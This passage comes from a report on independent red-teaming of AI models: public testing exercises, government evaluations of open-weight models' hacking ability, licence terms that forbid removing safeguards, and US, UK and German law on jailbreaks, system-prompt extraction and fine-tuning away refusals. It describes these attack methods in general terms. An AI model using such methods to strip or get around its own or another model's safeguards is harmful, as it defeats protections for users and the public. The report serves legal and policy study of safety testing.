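The challenge gave outsiders a reason to develop skills and an audience for what they found. But Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that OpenAI had not made clear which faults it already knew about or had fixed, so contestants could spend weeks on something the company had already found. Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at a games company who took part in the Columbia Convening, wanted OpenAI to explain how it decides which findings to act on.

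Other exercises have recruited members of the public. Kennedy and colleagues describe three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. The first enrolled 457 adult US residents through a pilot programme of the standards agency NIST. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel assistant to make mistakes and a film guide to reveal spoilers. In the second, testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software submitted by four companies. In the third, run with Singapore's media regulator, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages, and their results contributed to new benchmarks.

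The Singapore exercise addressed a gap that the Columbia Convening identified, because people who live in a country can notice insults and stereotypes that an outsider would miss. Such exercises also give people practice. But testing a model on spoilers and travel plans is very different from testing it on biological weapons, and the 2024 exercises depended on organisers and companies to provide the systems. The evidence that such exercises are useful comes largely from people who helped run them.

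### Who tested open-weight models in 2026

Government institutes ran some of the most demanding outside tests of the year. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had earlier examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 processors. It first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to make sure it had set the model up correctly. On that test DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI put it level with one about eight months old.

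The model may have seen some public test questions in training, or it may be worse at the kind of work PortBench involves. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to produce a particular outcome. But other researchers cannot rerun a private test, and CAISI is not neutral, since its duties include helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

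In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a few days before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

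Even these institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted at the time. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. ExploitBench is public, so a university could run it on Kimi K3, but the university could not easily reproduce the comparison with closed American models, which the institutes tested with some safeguards switched off.

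The simulated network would also be hard to replace, because a university would need experts to build a realistic one and check that the attack was possible. The university might be able to afford the tokens, since ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each would cost at most about $3,500 in total at DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices.

Private companies have begun to publish regular comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models keep refusing under common attacks. It also checks whether models still answer harmless questions, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

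The security company Gray Swan draws the attacks in its tests from 19 public red-teaming competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means an independent company can build up evaluation knowledge that other outsiders cannot use.

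### Would publishing company test material be enough?

Developers could solve some of these problems by publishing more material. With a list of known faults, contestants in a challenge like OpenAI's could concentrate on new ones. If developers released their graders and grading rules, outsiders could compare their own results with the developers'. Shared categories would also save researchers from relabelling one another's data.

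Prompt sets are harder to publish usefully because developers can train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model may then do well on the published prompts without being any safer. Companies could release older sets and keep a new one private for testing, but outsiders would still need new prompts of their own. Publishing detailed answers to questions about weapons would be dangerous.

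Research on tamper-resistant models suggests that skill would remain a problem. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistance defences often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defences, even the best hold out for only several hundred training steps. Small changes to the training settings can decide whether an attack works, so a tester has to know which ones to try. Motive may explain some of the difference, since people have less reason to break their own defence than someone else's. A published test can therefore make a model look secure until a more skilled or more determined tester attacks it.

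Outsiders can build red-teaming skill by practising on open models without any company's permission, although some licences restrict fine-tuning. But practice doesn't give them records of how people misuse these models. A developer could publish summaries of how people misuse its hosted models. These would help outsiders choose realistic threats to test, but they wouldn't cover the developer's open models. Researchers are developing ways to trace modified copies of a model from their weights. With current methods, mapping all the models on a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the map would show where a model had spread but not what people had asked it to do.

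## What do model licences allow a tester to do?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back, so it relies on a licence to set limits. Some licences let testers do almost anything, while others forbid them to remove a model's safeguards, even to find out how dangerous it is without them. Hosted models come with terms of service, which often restrict what customers may do with the model's outputs.

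### Four licences for open-weight models

The *Apache 2.0* licence, used for ordinary software since 2004, lets anyone use, change and share the material for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence text and mark the files they changed. Google adopted it for its newest open models (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Meta did the same in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". A developer can still publish a separate list of forbidden uses alongside an Apache licence, so a tester should check for one.

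Older models keep their older terms despite the change, and many testers still work on them. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, a list of forbidden uses. The policy forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", as well as helping anyone else do so.

The word "intentionally" seems to spare people who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it. Meta left the word out of a nearly identical rule for Chameleon, another of its models. The word does not help red-teamers, who remove safeguards on purpose. The same rule appeared in the terms for Llama 3.2 in September 2024. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, points out that those terms had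 no exception for good-faith research.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, cover earlier Gemma models but not Gemma 4. They do not mention removing safeguards, but they incorporate a separate Prohibited Use Policy, so a tester needs to check both documents. The terms forbid users to "encourage or permit" anyone else to break them.

*OpenRAIL* licences let people share a model freely but restrict what they use it for. The version that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", as Henderson and Lemley note. Developers have attached similar terms to language models. The licence has no exception for tests, so a researcher who asks such a model for a diagnosis, to see whether the answer is dangerous, has to rely on "provide" being read sensibly, to mean advising a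 patient rather than testing a model.

| | Apache 2.0 (2004) | Llama 4 licence and use policy (2025) | Gemma terms (April 2026) | Stable Diffusion OpenRAIL licence (August 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | No rule | Forbidden if intentional | No rule in the terms, but a separate policy applies | No rule |
| Forbidden uses | None | A long list, including malware and military uses | Illegal uses and those in the separate policy | A list that includes medical advice |
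| Sharing modified versions | Allowed with the licence text and a note of changes | Allowed with the licence text and an attribution notice; the use policy still applies | Allowed if the sharer binds recipients to the use restrictions | Allowed if the sharer binds recipients to the use restrictions |
| Limits by country | None | No licence to multimodal models for EU residents or EU-based companies | None | None |
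| Termination | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the material | Meta may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Google may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model and modified versions | The developer may restrict use that breaks the licence |
| Exception for research | Not needed | None for removing safeguards | None in the terms | None |

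The country limit applies to every Llama 4 model, because all of them are multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. A researcher who lives in the European Union therefore has no licence from Meta to run them, even for a test the use policy would allow.

California's AI Transparency Act can require a developer to end a licence. The Act makes certain developers put hidden marks in AI-generated content so that people can trace it. As Henderson and Lemley describe the 2024 text, a developer that licenses such a system must require its licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. A tester who disables the marks to see how easily a forger could do it might therefore lose the licence, even if the developer does not object to the test.

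### Using a hosted model's answers

Most companies that run hosted models don't claim to own the models' outputs, but many forbid customers to use those outputs to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley collected examples from 2023 and 2024, but companies revise these terms often, so a tester has to read the current version. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Microsoft's terms of July 2024 went further and forbade using its AI services, or data from them, to "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service".

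These rules are aimed at *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude. It said they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Testers also send large numbers of automated requests, but usually far fewer. For example, the repeated-request experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues produced 8,000 replies.

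Testers use hosted models in three ways that these rules may affect.

Using a hosted model as an attacker means having it write prompts meant to break another model. If the tester only reports which prompts worked, nobody has used the output to develop a model, so OpenAI's 2023 rule would probably not apply. The case is harder to judge if the target's developer trains the target to resist those prompts, because the hosted model's output has then helped to improve another model. Microsoft's "directly or indirectly" wording seems to cover this if the target is part of an AI service.

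Similar reasoning applies to a hosted model used as a *grader*. Publishing a failure rate in a paper doesn't create a model, but if a developer trains on the grader's labels, or uses its scores to choose between two versions of a model, the grader has contributed to the product. The same labels could therefore be acceptable in an academic paper but forbidden in a developer's training run.

Training an open *safety filter* carries the most risk. Suppose a university team has a hosted model label 10,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, then trains a small filter on the labels and gives it away. The team has certainly used the output to develop a model. Whether the filter competes with the hosted model is debatable, since a filter cannot hold a conversation, but AI companies offer filters too. The restriction in Microsoft's 2024 terms applied whether or not the new model competed. Anthropic's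 terms of May 2024 forbade building competing products or services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This could cover only models that compete with Anthropic's, or it could treat training any model as competition.

The team could avoid the problem by labelling the replies with a model under Apache 2.0, although a weaker model may make more mistakes. Some other open-weight licences are more restrictive. The redline in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Llama 3 users could not use its output to improve any other large language model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". They also quote a rule that forbids users of Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from Cohere, to generate synthetic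 data for commercial purposes, including to "benchmark" products. That rule could affect a testing company, but probably not a university.

Google claims no rights in what people generate with the earlier Gemma models, but its terms also cover any model that someone trains on Gemma's output "to perform similarly to Gemma". This includes a chatbot that imitates Gemma, but probably not a filter that only sorts replies into safe and unsafe.

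Some terms also limit how testers may send prompts. OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed automated collection of output only through its programming interface, so a tester could not use a script to collect output from the chatbot's website. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned automated tools altogether in its December 2023 terms.

### One test under three licences

Suppose a university tester wants to repeat the experiment from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. She downloads a model, fine-tunes away its refusals, gives it a knowledge test, measures how often it answers dangerous questions, and publishes the scores. She also wants to share the modified weights so others can check her result.

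Apache 2.0, which covers models such as Gemma 4, allows every step, so a tester doesn't need Google's permission. When she shares the weights, she must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark what she changed. She may still decide that the weights are too dangerous to publish, and other laws may limit what she does with dangerous output.

A tester may change the weights of an *earlier Gemma model*, but the Prohibited Use Policy determines whether she may remove its refusals. The terms themselves don't stop her from publishing the scores. If she shares the weights, she must include Google's use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in her own agreement with the recipients. She must also give them a copy of the terms, mark the changed files and attach a notice. Letting outside colleagues query the model on a website also counts as distribution, so most of these duties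 would apply even if she never sent anyone a file.

Google could end the tester's licence if she broke any term. She would then have to delete every copy of the original and modified models that she held or controlled. Her published scores would remain, but she could no longer rerun the test to answer a critic.

On an ordinary reading of the *Llama 4* terms, her first step is a breach, because fine-tuning away refusals intentionally removes a safety measure. No rule forbids publishing the scores, but describing her method would put evidence of the breach in writing. Sharing the weights could be a second breach, because it would help others use a model without its safeguards.

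She could still run the toolkit's knowledge test on Llama 4, because that test works with the safeguards in place. But she could not measure how often the model complies once its refusals are removed, which is the experiment's main purpose.

### Would the terms hold up in court?

Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable in the United States. A licence permits something that a copyright owner could otherwise forbid. Someone who breaks the conditions of an ordinary software licence can lose that permission, and the owner can then sue for copyright infringement. If nobody owns a copyright in the material, nobody can sue on that basis.

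The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. In March 2023 it said it would generally not treat someone who only writes a prompt as the author of the result. An AI company has an even weaker claim, since it doesn't write the prompt. OpenAI's terms assign to the user all of its rights in the output "if any", which leaves open whether it has any rights to assign.

Henderson and Lemley apply similar reasoning to weights. People choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. Weights may also be purely functional, like a procedure, which US copyright doesn't protect. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but a tester can usually run the same weights with other software.

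Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison between model weights and compiled software, which courts protect by copyright even though no human writes its ones and zeros by hand. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas the weights have no human-written original. Companies could also have trouble claiming copyright in their selection of training data, because much of that selection is automatic and they rarely own the underlying texts.

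Without copyright, a company must rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from the official site, but users often upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. The Gemma terms apply "regardless of the source" of the model and treat using it as acceptance. However, most US courts expect a company to give reasonable notice of its terms, so a company might struggle to bind a tester who never saw them.

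The same limit applies to output. If a tester publishes labels from a hosted model, someone else who trains a filter on them has made no promise to the company. Some terms could also fail because they restrict competition. In a case Henderson and Lemley cite, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its licence barred customers from competing with it for 99 years.

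A contract can also fail because of *preemption*, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting or duplicate state law. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract is state law, so a company may not be able to use a contract to claim the equivalent of copyright over material that copyright law leaves free. Courts usually ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim (Skadden, 2024), but they disagree on whether a contractual promise counts as one.

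In a 1996 case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, enforced a licence that came with a database and banned commercial use. But in 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim amounted to a claim for control over copying. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with a chatbot company that tries to control how customers reuse text it doesn't own.

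They also rely on *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a California ruling from May 2024. The social media company X sued a firm that had collected and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup ruled that X could not use its terms to build a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. If it could, the firm would lose its right to argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and X would gain control of material, such as user names, that Congress had left free. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* says the ruling has significant implications for companies that want to stop others from training AI on their sites.

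On this account, bans on using output to build competing models are the weakest terms, because they come closest to claiming copyright in the output. Terms against misuse have a better chance in court. An AI company suing people who had used its chatbot for a disinformation campaign, for example, could argue that it objected to the deception and not the copying.

It is unclear whether copyright law would preempt Llama's ban on removing safeguards. A tester removes refusals by altering the weights, and copyright gives owners control over altered versions, which favours preemption. Meta could reply that the ban exists to protect public safety and has little to do with copying.

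### Objections and later rulings

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a court might enforce some terms against someone who clicked to accept them, especially in the Seventh Circuit. They also consider the law on preemption unsettled. The *Bright Data* ruling came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The law professor Guy Rub supports the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. But he notes that judges in the Ninth Circuit have often rejected the more common form of the preemption argument in contract cases. The Ninth Circuit includes Santa Clara County, California, where Google's Gemma terms send disputes to court.

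A more basic objection is that the two halves of the argument may conflict. Preemption applies only to material within the general scope of copyright. If weights are a functional procedure, they might fall outside that scope, and federal copyright law would then have no basis for overriding a contract about them. An article on JD Supra raises the same doubt about *Bright Data*, since it's unclear how user names and likes could support preemption if copyright law doesn't cover them. An appeals court in Atlanta used similar reasoning in 2004, when it allowed a state claim over ideas because copyright excludes ideas.

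Henderson and Lemley call that decision an outlier. They cite other courts that have applied preemption to material copyright does not protect, so that a company cannot use a contract to restrict the use of facts or ideas. Their argument seems stronger for a chatbot's replies, which are text and resemble the works copyright normally covers, than for weights, which are long lists of numbers. A tester who uses a hosted model as a grader may therefore have a better defence than one who modifies Llama.

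Preemption is also a doctrine of US law, so a tester in Canada or Europe could not assume that a court would set the contract aside, even though scholars have questioned whether copyright protects weights in those places.

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. Meta had sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of an early Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies may be reluctant to sue because they trained their own models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. A ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could be used against them.

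According to Barry Sookman's blog (2025), Judge Stein in New York ruled in December 2025, in copyright litigation against OpenAI, that ignoring a website's instructions to automated crawlers does not break the law against bypassing copy protection. He also allowed some claims about AI-generated output to go forward. The case concerned what an AI company may take from others, so it does not settle what the company may forbid its own users to do.

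### Why a doubtful clause still deters testers

A university lawyer may conclude that the university would probably win a lawsuit over the test, and still advise against running it. Preemption is a defence, so the university could use it only after being sued, and would then have to pay lawyers to argue a point on which courts disagree. If the lawyer estimates a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend, the university would be taking on an expected legal cost of $5,000 to run a test that benefits the public. That $5,000 may be far more than the cost of the fine-tuning itself.

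Anyone who accepts the Gemma terms for an organisation promises that they have the authority to bind it. A doctoral student who downloads the model for a university project may not have that authority, and the university's lawyers may not learn of the agreement until something goes wrong. A university may want to stay on good terms with a company that funds its research or gives its staff early access to models. If the university depends on a model the company hosts, the company can close its account without going to court.

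Many researchers follow licence terms without any threat of legal action. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when a court would not enforce them. Some machine-learning researchers have described training on another company's output as "stealing". Criminals who want to exploit a weakness are unlikely to feel bound in this way, so a ban on removing safeguards may mainly stop people who would report it.

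Companies can remove terms that discourage testing without waiting for a court ruling. Midjourney's terms of December 2023 warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted material, which could involve deliberately producing infringing images. They complained that the warning discouraged their work, and Midjourney removed it.

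## Can a tester be sued or prosecuted for the methods used?

In the United States, a tester who jailbreaks a hosted model through their own account faces little risk of prosecution, and one who attacks an open-weight model on their own computer faces almost none. The risk rises if the tester bypasses a login, accesses other people's data, or keeps using a service after the company has told them to stop. Even when the method is legal, the company may sue for breach of its terms, and some test material is illegal to possess however the tester obtained it.

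### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) identifies the two provisions that matter most to people who attack AI systems. One forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtaining information from it. The other forbids knowingly sending a program, code or command in order to damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so prosecutors have used this provision against people who flood a server with traffic.

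Someone accesses a computer *without authorization* if they have no permission to use it, for example because they guessed a password. *Exceeding authorized access* applies to people who have some permission, such as a chatbot's customers. Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about what counted as exceeding it. Four courts, covering states such as Illinois and Texas, held that a person could break the law by obtaining information for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service. Three others, covering states such as New York and California, required the person to get around a technical barrier. A jailbreak that violated a chatbot's terms might therefore have been a federal crime in Chicago but not in San Francisco.

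The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department's rules allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular file or database. Their motive doesn't matter. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

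A customer who is allowed to send prompts to a chatbot therefore doesn't commit a federal crime just by sending one that the terms forbid. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too. A company might try to exploit this by writing terms that prohibit access to certain information, rather than certain uses of it.

The ruling also removes much of the doubt in the analysis by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who predicted its outcome. They considered a tester with a legitimate account on a paid image-recognition service, whose terms resembled those for Google's programming interfaces. In an *evasion attack*, the tester alters an input to get a wrong answer, for example by adding noise to an X-ray so that the system classifies it as normal. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this was unlikely to violate either provision under any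 reading, because the tester bypasses no barrier, breaks none of the assumed terms and does not damage the system. A jailbreak also works by changing the input, but many chatbots' terms now forbid it.

*Model stealing* resembles distillation, but its aim is to copy the model itself. Researchers had copied commercial models this way with more than 80 per cent accuracy, for less than $3. Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed terms that banned reverse engineering and building databases from the results. They saw breaking those terms as a possible violation only under the broad reading, which the Supreme Court has since rejected.

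A tester faces more risk when an attack reaches beyond their own conversation with the model. If they trick an AI agent into opening another customer's files, they have obtained information that was off limits. They can avoid this by setting up test accounts and attacking only those. Slowing the service for other people by sending too many requests could count as damage, and so could corrupting the data a live system learns from.

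Returning after a ban is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough to violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A banned tester who opens another account could face the same argument, although an automated suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter. *Van Buren* didn't address permission that a company has withdrawn.

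A company that sues under the CFAA usually must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It can count the cost of investigating an attack, but the Court in *Van Buren* linked losses to technological harm such as corrupted files. A company whose only complaint is bad publicity from a published jailbreak would therefore have a weak case.

The CFAA hardly applies to testing an open-weight model on the tester's own machine, because the tester decides who may use that machine. An agent built on the model could still break into someone else's computer over the internet. The CFAA requires intentional access, so it is unclear how a court would treat an agent that broke in without instructions from the tester.

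### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", provided they try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough on its own to justify charges.

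A tester who gets a chatbot to leak passwords is clearly looking for a security flaw, but the policy may not cover someone who tests for racial bias or bad medical advice. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and the Justice Department can change it at any time. Every state has its own computer crime law, and companies can still sue.

### Section 1201 and the request for an AI exemption

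Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly concerned with piracy, such as breaking the encryption on a DVD. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing or impairing it without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must "effectively" control access, which means people normally have to supply something, such as a password, to get in.

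A court may award damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If someone sent 8,000 jailbreak prompts to a hosted model, and a court counted each as a separate act, the minimum award would normally be $1.6 million. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an academic tester has much less reason to fear prosecution.

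Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with the system owner's permission, and it may not cover research on bias or harmful content.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. His supporters included the bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, the firm OpenPolicy and a group of academics. They wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of research on AI safety.

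A trade association for app developers, a coalition called Joint Creators II, and the bodies behind copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition. The copy-protection bodies feared that the exemption would extend to disc players and televisions with AI features. Joint Creators II argued that the petition's supporters had not identified any protection they needed to break, and that their real problem was the companies' terms of service.

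Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, largely agreed about the terms of service. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was valuable and likely lawful under copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. She reasoned that an exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account, and that the methods the researchers described probably didn't violate section 1201 anyway. The Librarian adopted her recommendation in the final rule of 28 October (Library of Congress, 2024).

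Perlmutter concluded that opening a new account after a ban, or using an account in breach of the terms, isn't circumvention, because the person still gives the login system valid credentials. Most trial courts that had considered similar conduct agreed, though breaking into the login system would be different.

*Rate limits*, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, don't legally count as access controls, because users comply by waiting and don't have to supply a password or anything else. Waiting longer after each error is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI publishes instructions for doing it. Based on the little evidence available, Perlmutter also thought switching between internet addresses probably wasn't circumvention.

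*Jailbreak prompts* raised the most technical questions. Perlmutter considered filters, refusal training and hidden instructions added to the user's prompt. None of these safeguards requires a password or anything similar, and they let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system appears to process it like any other prompt. Perlmutter reached a similar view of *fine-tuning* that weakens a model's refusals. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident, so the original training is unlikely to count as an effective control.

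The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register on these exemptions, wanted her to grant this one. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits. But it thought a jailbreak could be circumvention if it extracted a *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, that the developer had trained the model not to reveal. The argument for circumvention is stronger here than for an ordinary jailbreak, because the tester obtains text that the company was trying to keep from users. But copyright might not protect a short list of instructions, and the model's refusal to reveal them is still not a lock that a password would open.

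NTIA also asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research, arguing that biased output could be a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission, which would have excluded most tests of hosted models. She was concerned about waiving permission because answering large numbers of prompts can be expensive for a company.

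### A partial win, and the next round

Some supporters of the exemption welcomed the Office's reasoning even though they had lost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called it "good news" that the Office had clarified that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne took a similar view in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. An exemption would have protected people who met its conditions but might have suggested that everyone else was breaking the law, a risk Perlmutter gave as one of her reasons for refusing.

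The victory is partial because a court doesn't have to follow the Register's view. Perlmutter also based her conclusions on the evidence submitted, described several of them as likely, and said she was not approving the conduct. For example, her view of new accounts concerns only section 1201, so using one could still be unauthorized access under the CFAA.

Perlmutter limited her analysis to hosted models because the supporters gave no example of section 1201 hindering research on open ones. According to one paper they cited, independent testers concentrated on Meta's open models to avoid losing their accounts. Her reasoning about safeguards seems to apply at least as well to a downloaded copy. But decrypting a model extracted from a phone app is circumvention if copyright protects the model or the software around it. The existing security exemption might cover a tester who lawfully acquired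 the phone and is looking for a security flaw.

Petitions for the next round were due by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October, the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its overview names only the repair class, so it doesn't show whether anyone asked again for an AI research exemption. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

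The security research exemption looks likely to be renewed. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, by Blaze and Bellovin, asked the Copyright Office to renew it. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review. Renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

### Fraud

Federal *wire fraud* is a scheme to obtain money or property by telling a significant lie over electronic communications. It carries up to 20 years in prison. Many jailbreaks involve a lie, such as a claim to be a doctor, but this is far from an ordinary fraud case because the tester lies to a model and gets only a reply, usually one they have paid for.

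Lying to the company is more serious. A tester might use a false name to get around a ban, or invent a university post to receive free credits. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that lying to obtain money or property can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim to lose money. A tester who used a false name therefore can't defend themselves just by showing that they paid full price. They could still argue that access to a chatbot isn't property under the wire fraud statute. With an open-weight model, fraud could arise only if the tester lied to get the weights or the computing power, because the tests themselves don't deceive anyone.

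### The United Kingdom and Germany

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to intentionally gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Unlike section 1201, the Act doesn't require the person to get past any protection. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent for "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it, so a company might argue that it consented to ordinary prompts but not to jailbreaks.

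The 2006 case *DPP v Lennon* gives this argument some support. A teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving ordinary email, but not to a flood of messages meant to disrupt the system. A single jailbreak doesn't disrupt a service, so a court might well decide that *Lennon* doesn't apply. The prosecution would also have to prove that the tester knew they lacked consent, which would be easier if the terms of service forbade jailbreaks.

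The Act also forbids supplying a tool if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for a computer misuse offence, which could worry people who publish attack software. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

German law is narrower on this point. Section 202a of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who accesses data not meant for them, but only if they overcome special protection against unauthorised access. The maximum sentence is three years. A jailbreak sent from a valid account probably doesn't break this law, because the tester has permission to use the service and overcomes no login or encryption. Extracting a hidden system prompt is less clearly legal, since the prompt isn't meant for the user and a court might regard the model's refusals as special protection.

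However, German courts don't require the protection to be strong. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000. He had found a password in software made by Modern Solution, used it to open a database, and helped publicize that customers' data were exposed. A higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction. In November 2024 the justice ministry proposed an exemption for security research, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

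In both countries, these offences largely don't apply to a tester who works on an open-weight model on their own computer, because the tester controls access to that computer.

### Is the fear greater than the risk?

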